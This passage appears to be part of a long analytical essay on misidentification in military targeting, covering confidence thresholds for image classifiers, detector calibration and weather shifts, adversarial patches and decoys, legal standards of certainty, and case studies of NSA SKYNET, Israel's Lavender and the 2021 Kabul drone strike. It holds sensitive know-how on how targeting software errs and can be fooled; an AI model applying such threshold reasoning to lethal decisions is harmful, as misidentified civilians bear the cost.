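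Small Wars Journal argues that AI makes such mistakes more dangerous, because the 2003 failure was in a single battery while a faulty model would repeat its error in every unit that used it. The warning about shared models is sound, but the article overstates the contrast, since only the missing codes were specific to that battery and the overly broad criteria were generic. A shared fault is also easier to correct everywhere, provided somebody finds it and every unit installs the correction.

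The success of cooperative IFF carries over much less well to identifying civilians. IFF depends on friendly forces agreeing in advance to carry transponders and keys, and no such agreement covers civilian trucks. The nearest equivalent is a protective emblem such as the red cross, which software can look for. Like a friendly reply, the emblem is a reason not to shoot, but its absence shows very little because most civilian vehicles don't have one. An image classifier therefore has to work without cooperative IFF, the part of combat identification that works best.

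Urgency is also usually a weaker excuse for misidentifying ground targets. A Patriot crew had seconds or a minute to decide because a real missile would have killed people if they had waited. A launcher about to fire can create similar pressure, but there is usually time to take another look at a parked truck, and almost always at a building. A staff that copies the fast procedures of air defense when there is time to look again accepts the risk of misidentification without the urgency that justified it.

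Air-defense investigators also have the advantage that radar measures height in feet, so they could tell from the Vincennes tapes that the aircraft was climbing when the crew said it was descending. A label such as "launcher" is an interpretation, and investigators cannot tell from the label alone whether the image supported it. They would need the original video, each label with its time, and a copy of what the officer saw on the screen to learn as much from a mistaken strike on a truck.

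## Setting the confidence threshold

An image classifier that labels a truck "launcher" also gives the label a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and reports a launcher only if the score reaches a set threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad it would be to strike a civilian truck and how much good it would do to destroy a launcher. Software tests can't measure either of these, so setting the threshold is not a purely technical decision, even though a technician can change it in seconds.

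### What a threshold implies

Assume for the moment that the score is an accurate probability, p, that the truck beside the village is a launcher. Let B be the benefit of striking it if it is one, and L the loss from striking it if it is not. Both are relative to leaving the truck alone, so B includes preventing whatever the launcher would otherwise have done. A strike gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

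p > L / (L + B)

If a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

The rule also works in reverse. A threshold of t implies that a mistaken strike is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a correct one is good, which is 19 times at 0.95 and four times at 0.80. A technician who lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 to get more detections has cut the relative weight of a mistaken strike by almost four-fifths, perhaps without realizing it.

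The rule compares striking with doing nothing, but it is often possible to look again first. Suppose L is nine times B and p is 0.92, just over the threshold. Striking at once is worth 0.92B − (0.08 × 9B), or 0.20B. Suppose also that another drone pass would settle what the truck is, but the truck has an even chance of getting away first. Waiting is then worth half of 0.92B, or 0.46B, more than twice as much. So a score above the threshold is a good reason to strike only when nobody can take another useful look in time. The rule also covers only mistaken identity. A strike on a real launcher can still kill villagers, so the commander also has to judge proportionality.

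A decision-support system can use a low threshold for showing a truck to an analyst, because a false alert takes the analyst a few minutes to dismiss, but the standard for striking the truck has to be high. The arrangement fails if the analyst approves nearly everything, because the low threshold then becomes the standard for striking.

### Twenty military trucks among a thousand

In a hypothetical example, software examines 1,000 trucks, of which 20 are military. It detects 95 percent of the military trucks, or 19 of them. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent, so it also flags 49 of the 980 civilian trucks, and 28 percent of its reports are correct. If the false-positive rate were 0.5 percent, it would flag about 5 civilian trucks, and about 80 percent of its reports would be correct.

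Better software or sharper images might bring that improvement without missing any more military trucks. Raising the threshold on the same software usually means missing more of them, because some military trucks also get low scores, for instance when trees half cover them. The table shows what three settings of the same software might produce.

| Threshold | Military trucks found | Military trucks missed | Civilian trucks flagged | Reports that are correct |
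|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| Middle | 14 | 6 | About 5 | 74% |
| High | 8 | 12 | 0.5 on average | 94% |

Suppose a force struck every truck the software reported. If a mistaken strike were as bad as a correct one is good, the middle setting would be best. If it were nine times as bad, then with the same software and the same trucks, only the high setting would do more good than harm, and the force would have to accept missing 12 of the 20 military trucks.

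The last column can mislead an officer about an individual truck. Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the middle one adds 6 military trucks and between 4 and 5 civilian ones, so only about 58 percent of the added reports are correct. Lowering it again, to the low setting, adds 5 military trucks and 44 civilian ones, so only about 10 percent of those reports are correct. A headquarters that ran short of targets and made this second change would mostly be adding civilian trucks.

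The results also depend on where the software is used. At a depot where half of 1,000 trucks are military, the low setting would find 475 of the 500 military trucks and wrongly flag 25 civilian ones, so 95 percent of its reports would be correct. Using the same setting on the road past the village would be reckless, because a smaller share of the trucks there are military.

### Why a score is not a probability

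All of this assumes that a detection scored 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of being correct, which is true only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors perform on unfamiliar data, reports that researchers usually study calibration on images like those in the training data, and that it often fails on other images. The detector may then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and the error can differ by object type, size or region.

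Engineers can correct the scores afterward. They run the detector on images whose contents they know, measure how often it is right at each score, and fit a curve that converts scores into those frequencies. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. This simple correction beat Cal-DETR, a detector designed to be calibrated from the start, by more than 7 points on a measure of the gap between scores and accuracy.

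However, the correction requires labeled images from the conditions in which the detector will be used. An army can photograph its own trucks in any weather, but at the start of a war it may have few images of enemy launchers in their hiding places.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a correct detection. A detector draws a box around each object, and tests commonly accept the box if it overlaps enough with one that a person drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5. If a box is one pixel too far right and one pixel too low, the overlap is still 0.91 for a vehicle 40 pixels wide and 40 high. For a person who takes up 4 pixels by 4, it is 0.39, and the test counts the detection as wrong even though the person is there. *Correctness Metric Matters*, which deals with tiny people in infrared drone images, argues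 that labelling detections this way corrupts training before anyone can correct the scores, and proposes a measure that doesn't depend on size in this way.

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the probability of the classification the engineers tested. A score of 0.95 for "truck" means a 95 percent probability that the object is a truck. It does not measure the probability that the truck is military, still less that an attack on it would be lawful.

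### Unfamiliar places and weather

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on conditions, including how large objects appear in the image. *LiG-DETR* (2026) presents a new detector and tests it on drone images from five settings absent from its training: sun, dusk, fog, night and rain. It measures average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. The new detector averaged 29.1, compared with 24.1 for an existing detector, RF-DETR-L. It scored 57.1 on large objects, 39.2 on medium ones and 16.5 on small ones. Another detector, Dome-DETR-L, did worse overall (26.5) but better on small objects (18.9). Objects look smaller from higher up, so the best choice of detector depends partly on how high the drone will fly.

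Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a score of 29.1 does not mean that 29.1 percent of reports were correct, and a commander can't use it to predict how many mistakes the software will make at the threshold in use. A buyer who chooses software by average precision still needs the error rates at that threshold.

A detector's accuracy also depends on where it is used. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that vehicle detectors get worse when roads, city layouts, vehicle types or camera angles change. Their project, which involved the US Army Research Laboratory, used generative AI to make labeled aerial images for additional training, and introduced new test images from Utah and New Zealand. Average precision was 4 to 23 percent better than with ordinary training on images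 from the original location, and 7 to 40 percent better than with methods that adapt a detector using unlabeled images. Armies can therefore reduce the problem, but the wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the location. These detectors only had to find vehicles, which is easier than telling a launcher from a water tanker.

The cause of a detector's failure is often hard to identify. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that DOTAv2, a widely used set of aerial images, comes disproportionately from certain places and times. If images of one region are also mostly from one season, a tester cannot tell which of the two caused the errors. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) avoids this problem by using simulation to vary the weather while keeping the aerial setting constant. It includes six sets of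 images, six baseline detectors and further tests in mixed weather. This makes the cause of errors clearer, though simulated fog may differ from real fog.

Military detectors may be better than any of these, but they have the same problem. An armed force can measure how severe the problem is only by testing the detectors where it will use them.

### Deliberate deception

Enemies deliberately try to fool detectors, which adds to the errors caused by fog. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) deals with one method, designing a pattern that makes a detector miss or misclassify a vehicle. A pattern that works in a digital image may fail when printed and placed on a real roof, where the light and camera angle change. Decoys are an older method that requires no knowledge of the software.

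Raising the threshold does little against a good decoy, which is built to look like a launcher and will score high. It also makes real launchers easier to hide, because a pattern or a tarpaulin then needs to lower the score only slightly. The ICRC argues that deception and countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, and that users must understand how the weapon would react to them. A calibration curve from before the war cannot show how it would react, because the enemy will adapt to the detector.

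### One threshold, different risks

An overall error rate can hide which objects a weapon misidentifies. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, imagines a weapon that correctly identifies 99 percent of enemy armored vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armored vehicle. If it came across 10 armored vehicles and 20 school buses, it would strike about 10 armored vehicles and 2 buses.

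Trumbull proposes changing how the commander uses the weapon. It could be sent at night, when the buses would be empty, and the operator could keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. In terms of the formula, the first measure reduces L, and the second reduces the number of buses the weapon encounters. Both are sensible, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object, so the first measure reduces the harm from a mistake but not its likelihood.

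Errors can also fall mainly on one group. Suppose, in the example of 1,000 trucks, four-fifths of the civilian trucks are on the plain and one-fifth are in the hills, where people drive older models that were rare in the software's training data. An overall false-positive rate of 0.5 percent could consist of 0.1 percent on the plain and 2.1 percent in the hills. Under the same threshold, drivers in the hills would face 21 times the risk of being misidentified that drivers on the plain face. If the people in the hills belong to a different ethnic group, the software discriminates against them even though nobody gave it any information about ethnicity. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that military AI can reproduce and amplify existing discrimination in ways that are hard to detect. In this case, a tester could detect it by counting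 the errors for each area separately, but would first have to suspect that the areas differ.

### How much certainty the law requires

The law does not specify a probability. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* summarizes the requirement as a "reasonable level of certainty" that the target is a valid military objective, and notes that sources explain it slightly differently. Michael Schmitt, a law professor associated with West Point, lists several versions in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023). The rules of engagement card for US troops in Iraq used "reasonable certainty". The United States has used "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes. The British manual applies the presumption of civilian status only where there is "substantial doubt".

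The strictest-sounding standard, "near certainty," came from US policy, which a president can change. The Intercept (2025) reported that President Trump had rolled back limits on strikes outside conventional battlefields and broadened the range of people US forces could target.

In 2023 the Pentagon added a presumption of protection to its Law of War Manual, but it did not specify how much certainty is enough. Commanders may attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify the target and reduce the risk to civilians. What is reasonable may depend on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The risk to civilians and the expected advantage are close to L and B.

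Some military lawyers disliked the change. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argue that Additional Protocol I requires treating someone as a civilian only when there is doubt, whereas the new manual seems to make civilian status the starting point for every target. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War), Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, objects that the Pentagon tells commanders to overcome a presumption without saying how much information that takes.

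Cox would instead use the standard in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, under which attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker knows that they are civilians. This standard is clearer but a poor guide for setting a threshold. An attacker who thinks a truck is 60 percent likely to be civilian does not know that it is, so attacking it would not be a crime under this standard. Cox accepts that an attacker can still break the law in less serious ways, such as by failing to take precautions. A threshold should help prevent those violations too.

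### Putting a number on doubt

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues for a numerical threshold. Software needs exact parameters, so armed forces that use it must decide what level of certainty counts as an absence of doubt. Vestner gives 80 percent as an example and says that the level could vary with the situation, the target and the potential harm to civilians, but should never fall below 50 percent. Allies might also make the law clearer by sharing their thresholds, though Vestner acknowledges that states may prefer vague law because it gives them more freedom.

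By the formula, a threshold of 80 percent means that a mistaken strike is four times as bad as a correct one is good, and a threshold of 50 percent means that the harm and the benefit are equal. Many people who would accept "80 percent certain" might reject the same standard if it were stated as a four-to-one ratio. An 80 percent threshold also permits many mistakes in a large campaign. If a force struck 1,000 targets that each had exactly an 80 percent chance of being military, about 200 would not be.

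*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a fixed threshold of certainty. In practice, commanders weigh the whole situation, and Schmitt argues that the more valuable the target, the more doubt an attacker may accept. The formula is consistent with this, since L / (L + B) falls as B rises.

However, the formula permits more than the law should. If B were nine times L, it would allow a strike on a truck with a 90 percent chance of being civilian. Vestner's minimum would rule this out. In 2016 Schmitt and two colleagues also urged the Pentagon to recognize a presumption of civilian status where most of the evidence pointed that way. A reasonable compromise is to set a legal minimum and use the formula only to decide how far above it the threshold should be.

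The ICRC objects more basically that deciding whether someone is a civilian requires a qualitative judgment that depends on context, which nobody can reduce to a formula or a numerical value in a target profile. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Hague think tank HCSS, warns that once staff turn legal and ethical judgments into thresholds, the numbers often overshadow humanitarian concerns. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that protection for civilians can erode as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment.

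These are good reasons not to let a score decide that an attack is lawful, but weaker reasons not to set a threshold at all. Any system that reports launchers above a certain score already has a threshold, and if commanders and lawyers refuse to discuss it, the developer's default will stay in place. An explicit number is at least open to challenge. It should serve only as a minimum, so that the software cannot propose a strike when the score is below it, and a person assesses the target when the score is above it. This safeguard does not answer the ICRC's objection to autonomous weapons, because with those weapons nobody reviews the target once the score passes the threshold.

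### Who sets it, and who may change it

The commander who will answer for the strikes should choose the threshold, with legal advice, after engineers have measured the errors at each setting in local conditions, separately for each region and type of vehicle. Engineers should not make the choice themselves, since they have no special knowledge of what a launcher or a villager's life is worth. But B is the attacker's own gain, while much of L falls on people who have no say, so a commander in a hurry will be tempted to overrate B and underrate L. A higher headquarters should therefore set a minimum threshold, preferably before the operation begins. Vestner suggests putting any requirement for extra certainty from AI in doctrine, directives and rules of engagement, which would also be good places for this minimum.

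Companies also want a say in how armed forces use their models. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became a confrontation over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on AI in war. A developer should be able to refuse to support a setting it considers unsafe, and must disclose any default it has chosen. But the developer doesn't know the military situation well enough to choose the threshold for a particular valley.

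During an operation, anyone on duty should be able to raise the threshold, because doing so mainly risks missing targets and a commander can quickly reverse the decision. This freedom would need limits in air defense, where a missed missile can kill people within a minute. Lowering the threshold should require written approval from the level above the commander who wants more targets, and the approval should expire after a set time. A shortage of targets is not a good reason to lower it. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines the duty to verify targets using the example of Lavender, Israeli software for identifying suspected militants. Lavender's reported cut-offs raise the same issue when the targets are people.

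A software update can change the effective threshold even if nobody changes the setting, because a score of 0.90 in the new version may correspond to a different probability. The ICRC says states must repeat the legal review of an autonomous weapon if a change in how it functions affects how it selects or engages targets. By the same reasoning, an armed force should recheck the threshold after every software update, sensor change or move to a new region.

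The record should show the threshold in force at the time of each strike, who set it and why, the software version, the target's score, the error rates the commander saw, and what investigators later found at the site. Strikes alone give a biased sample because nobody inspects the trucks that the software rejected. An armed force should have analysts regularly examine a random selection of these trucks. Otherwise, a commander who wants to lower a high threshold can only guess how many launchers the software misses at that setting.

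## Identifying people by their behavior

A camera can record a launcher's shape, but a fighter out of uniform may look like a civilian. Armed forces therefore try to recognize such fighters by their behavior. Pattern-of-life analysis uses a record of a person's movements, contacts and routines to infer whether that person is a fighter.

The record of a person's behavior can come from drone video, phone data, intercepted messages, social media and photographs. Analysts or software turn it into features, which are measurable traits such as how many cell towers a phone connects to in a week, how many calls it receives, or whether its owner shares a chat group with a known militant. Software can then score how closely each person resembles people already believed to be militants. Anyone who scores high enough gets a label, such as "courier" or "operative."

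Labeling someone an "operative" is partly a legal conclusion. The Israel Defense Forces describe the law as allowing attacks on members of an organized armed group and on people who directly participate in hostilities. Membership depends on a person's role in the group, and lawyers disagree about which roles count. Under guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, members are people whose continuous function is to fight, which excludes a group's fundraisers and recruiters. The United States takes a broader view. A developer who trains software to find "operatives" has to choose between these definitions, if only by choosing the training examples.

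The wreck of a truck can show whether it was a launcher, but a body seldom shows what role the dead person had.

### Signature strikes

The United States attacked people based on their behavior long before the current generation of AI. In a signature strike, the attacker doesn't know who the targets are, only that their behavior matches a "signature" associated with militants. The CIA used these strikes in Pakistan from about 2008, and the government never published a full list of signatures.

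Some American officials thought the criteria were too loose. In 2012 the New York Times reported a joke among State Department officials that the CIA would take three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp. Skeptics also said that men loading fertilizer onto a truck might be bombmakers or farmers. In 2013 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepted some signatures, such as handling explosives, as sufficient grounds for attack, but rejected others, including being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity.

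US military strikes have also relied on ambiguous behavior. Airwars (2023) reviewed declassified American records and found that a May 2017 strike hit a vehicle because of its speed, killing two people, both children. In December 2016, coalition forces watched a building in Raqqa, Syria, for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians.

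Analysts can also treat someone as guilty because of the people they are with. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes a drone crew arguing over whether one of the people below was a child. The pilot said that assisting a "MAM," a military-aged male, "means he's guilty."

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to automate this kind of inference with phone records from Pakistan. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked slide presentation dated June 2012, describes a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Analysts knew which phones seven couriers used and wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phone identifiers. They used 80 features of each phone's calls and travel, but not whom it called.

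The simplest method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. A better one, called a random forest, combined the results of many decision trees, each of which sorted phones by a series of tests on their features. To evaluate it, analysts left out each courier in turn, trained the software on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked how highly the omitted courier scored. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

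The table gives the results at a setting that misses half the couriers. The last column counts phones that the NSA had already selected for surveillance.

| Method | Innocent phones flagged | Already under surveillance, among the 500 top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 on average |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% or 43%, depending on the features | Not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 5 |
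| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 21 |

Even the two lowest rates would mean about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms among 55 million phones. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes a different criticism from Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He said there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that testing it on its own training records would make the results "ridiculously optimistic."

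The slides show that analysts did hold each courier out of training, which partly answers Ball's objection. But with only seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the success rate by 14 percentage points. Analysts also chose the extra training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they partly taught the software their own idea of how couriers travel.

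The last column shows how often the software agreed with the NSA's earlier suspicions, which could themselves be wrong, so it does not measure accuracy. Among phones that had visited both Peshawar and Lahore, the top-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The NSA's slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. A reporter who interviews militants may travel much as their couriers do, so the software could measure the journeys perfectly and still support a false conclusion about the traveler.

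The NSA called the results preliminary, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that nobody outside the agency knows what it did with them, so treating the slides as a kill list would be unfair. Ball also told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm. Finding 21 hits in a list of 500 is about 33 times better than chance, which makes the list useful for deciding whose phone to examine next, but it would be a terrible basis for a strike.

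### Lavender

Israel went much further in Gaza, according to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024). Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023.

They said the army's Lavender software used mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The score expressed how likely a person was to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender had learned from the features of known members, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. (Another system, the Gospel, marks buildings.)

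The army needed so many names because, after October 7, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including junior members whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked. In earlier wars, officers had cross-checked the evidence on a few dozen senior militants before approving attacks on their homes.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that it had identified about 90 percent of them correctly, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The sample was probably large enough, since a sample of 300, for example, would give a margin of error between 3 and 4 percentage points.

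Staff counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed many civilians. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data included civil defense workers and other employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. Even if the 10 percent error rate was accurate, it would mean about 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people.

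The 90 percent figure also applied only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold." When the army defined operatives more broadly, B. said, the software started to flag police and civil defense workers. The people added by either change are likely to include a larger share of civilians than those already on the list.

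B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly listening to confirm that the voice was a man's, because the armed groups' military wings had no women. B. described this contribution as "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Sharkey rejects this kind of approval. Listening for a man's voice could not catch the error that B. said was most common, in which a militant had given a phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

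Officers then used other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, to track marked people and learn when they entered their family homes. The air force bombed many of them there, usually at night. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Two sources said the army also set a fixed number of civilians, up to 15 or 20, whom it could kill along with any junior militant. If so, officers were no longer judging either identity or proportionality case by case.

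The IDF rejects this account. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and says it uses no AI that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It says analysts must examine each target independently and commanders must weigh civilian harm for each strike.

The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a machine that finds people who resemble known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," but also emphasized that people made the final decisions. The IDF's statement about its directives may still be true, because an army can require an independent examination even if its officers spend only 20 seconds on each name.

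*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, finds that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests the military used AI more to gain speed than accuracy. The officers' accounts deserve considerable weight because they agree on the main points and several officers described their own conduct. Their accounts are much weaker evidence of how often Lavender was wrong, because nobody has published the sample.

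### What has emerged since

Later reporting has revealed more about the surveillance and the pressure for targets than about Lavender's accuracy. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after its own review supported parts of a Guardian report that Unit 8200 kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers.

In late 2026, +972 and Local Call published a further investigation. According to a summary by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Agency (2026), Israel's military chief told the cabinet 48 hours into the war that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. When the chief replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said targets didn't matter and ordered the military to flatten buildings. By the 35th day, the military said it had struck 15,000 targets.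 Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

That argument also applies to accurate software. If leaders want a certain number of strikes and adjust the cut-off until they have enough names, a more accurate classifier won't restrain them. The quoted exchange is evidence of the pressure, but it doesn't show who changed Lavender's cut-off or by how much.

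Legal critics have become more categorical. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates humanitarian law. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. Israeli courts have done little to test the officers' claims. *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended* (Owen, 2026) reports that Israel has convicted only two soldiers of harming Palestinians since October 7.

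### Eight hours in Kabul

People can misread someone's routine even when no classifier is involved. On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who worked for an American aid group, and nine other civilians. Three days earlier, a bomb at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 other people.

General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of Central Command, gave a timeline of the strike in a briefing (US Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before it, American staff received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. One recurring detail was a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, when Ahmadi's white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed the car until 4:53 p.m., when a missile hit it in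 a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport.

The table combines McKenzie's account with Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

| What the staff saw | How they read it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the compound | The car in the threat reports | The most common kind of car in Afghanistan |
| The driver receiving a bag | A method from the airport attack | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
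| Men loading heavy containers | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was erratic |
| A man walking up to the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A fireball after the strike | Explosives in the car | A propane tank behind it |

At about the time Ahmadi and two other men unloaded bags and jugs at the aid group's office, a report arrived that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies. The report may well have been accurate about somebody else, but the staff assumed it referred to the car they were already watching, much as the Vincennes crew attributed another aircraft's Mode 2 reply to the airliner.

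Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the staff had genuinely believed that the car was an imminent threat, mainly because of how they interpreted intelligence and the car's movements. Said blamed errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to fit new facts to an existing belief) and breakdowns in communication, but found no violation of the law of war. According to The Intercept (2021), he also acknowledged that the Corolla the staff were actually looking for was never under surveillance.

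McKenzie said that "this was not a rushed strike" but also that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but not long enough to learn what its driver does on an ordinary day. Airwars notes that collecting water was a normal part of Ahmadi's work. Footage from the previous week might have shown him doing the same thing, which would have made the containers look much less suspicious.

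Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission and a review of how staff check for civilians. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that one proposal was to have someone ask what else could explain the observed behavior. Just Security calls it hard to believe that the military had no such safeguard already. It also points out that the staff did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American aid organization. A list of such offices would have helped the person looking for innocent explanations.

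### Uses and dangers

The same kind of surveillance can spare civilians or endanger them, depending on when the commander chooses to strike. Two days before the Kabul strike, a US drone attacked an ISIS-K planner in Nangarhar province. American staff reportedly waited until the planner's wife and children had left the compound (Geographical Imaginations, 2023). In Gaza, officers reportedly used similar knowledge of people's routines to bomb them when their families were likely to be home.

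Pattern-of-life analysis can also test other evidence. If an informant says that someone carries messages between two towns every Thursday, phone records can show whether that person's phone makes the trip. The records can clear a suspect as easily as implicate one. B. offered another defense, that a statistical system deserved more trust than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago." Angry people do misjudge, but grieving soldiers and their commanders can also choose a system's training data and cut-off.

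Association is a weak basis for attack because suspicion can spread from one person to the next. Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. In Kabul, the staff treated Ahmadi's cousin as a combatant because they had already misidentified Ahmadi. If software scores people partly by their contacts, a false label on one person can raise the scores of everyone that person calls.

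Strikes can also distort the training data. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men killed in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence proved them innocent. If analysts used these deaths as confirmed examples, the software would learn from mistaken strikes as if they had been correct. Nobody has shown publicly that Lavender or SKYNET was trained this way, but an armed force would have to take deliberate steps to prevent it.

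War also changes how civilians behave. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a machine much like Lavender and lists frequent changes of phone or address as signs that a person is a militant. But one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and bombing forces many families to move. If Lavender used these signs, the bombing would have made civilians look more like militants.

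### What would count as corroboration

A sign is useful only if militants show it much more often than other people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of car bombers and 30 percent of ordinary drivers in a city use a certain model of car. Seeing that model triples the odds that the driver is a bomber. Four independent signs of that strength would multiply the odds by 81. If the driver's initial chance of being a bomber was one in 10,000, the chance after all four signs would still be under 1 percent.

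In practice the signs are rarely independent. Ahmadi's stops, passengers and cargo all had the same innocent explanation: he was an aid worker doing errands. If the staff had taken that explanation seriously, the additional signs would have given them almost no further reason to suspect him. They cross-checked what they saw for hours, but mostly against threat reports that they were already reading with the same suspicion.

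Before anyone treats a behavioral label as grounds for an attack, an analyst should have evidence from a source that did not contribute to the score. That evidence should establish what the person does for the armed group, under a legal definition that lawyers settled before developers trained the software. A captured membership record might show this, but another record of calls to the same militant would not. The analyst also needs to confirm that the suspect is still using the phone, and hearing a male voice on it is not enough. A different analyst should look for innocent explanations and have the authority to stop the strike until someone has ruled them out.

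Staff should also audit random samples at every cut-off, using evidence that the software never had and reviewers who don't know the scores. If they cannot get independent evidence about a person, they can use the score to decide whom to investigate, but the legal presumption of civilian status should still protect that person from attack. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not require any of these safeguards for a decision-support system such as Lavender.

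These checks would take far longer than 20 seconds. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a proper check took one hour, which is probably optimistic, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. An army unwilling to wait that long would have to attack fewer people.

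## Finding out whether civilians are present

An army that has correctly identified a militant in a house still has to find out who else is inside. Proportionality and precautions both depend on the answer. A drone camera cannot see through a roof, so planners have to estimate how many civilians are inside and how many an attack would harm.

### How planners make the estimate

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) describes the American method. Defense Daily reports that commands now use a classified successor. But an August 2026 course syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) still lists a casualty worksheet and weapon-effects tables, so the basic approach has probably changed little.

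Staff have to answer five questions before an attack. Has someone positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them? If not, how many civilian casualties will there be? Would that be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

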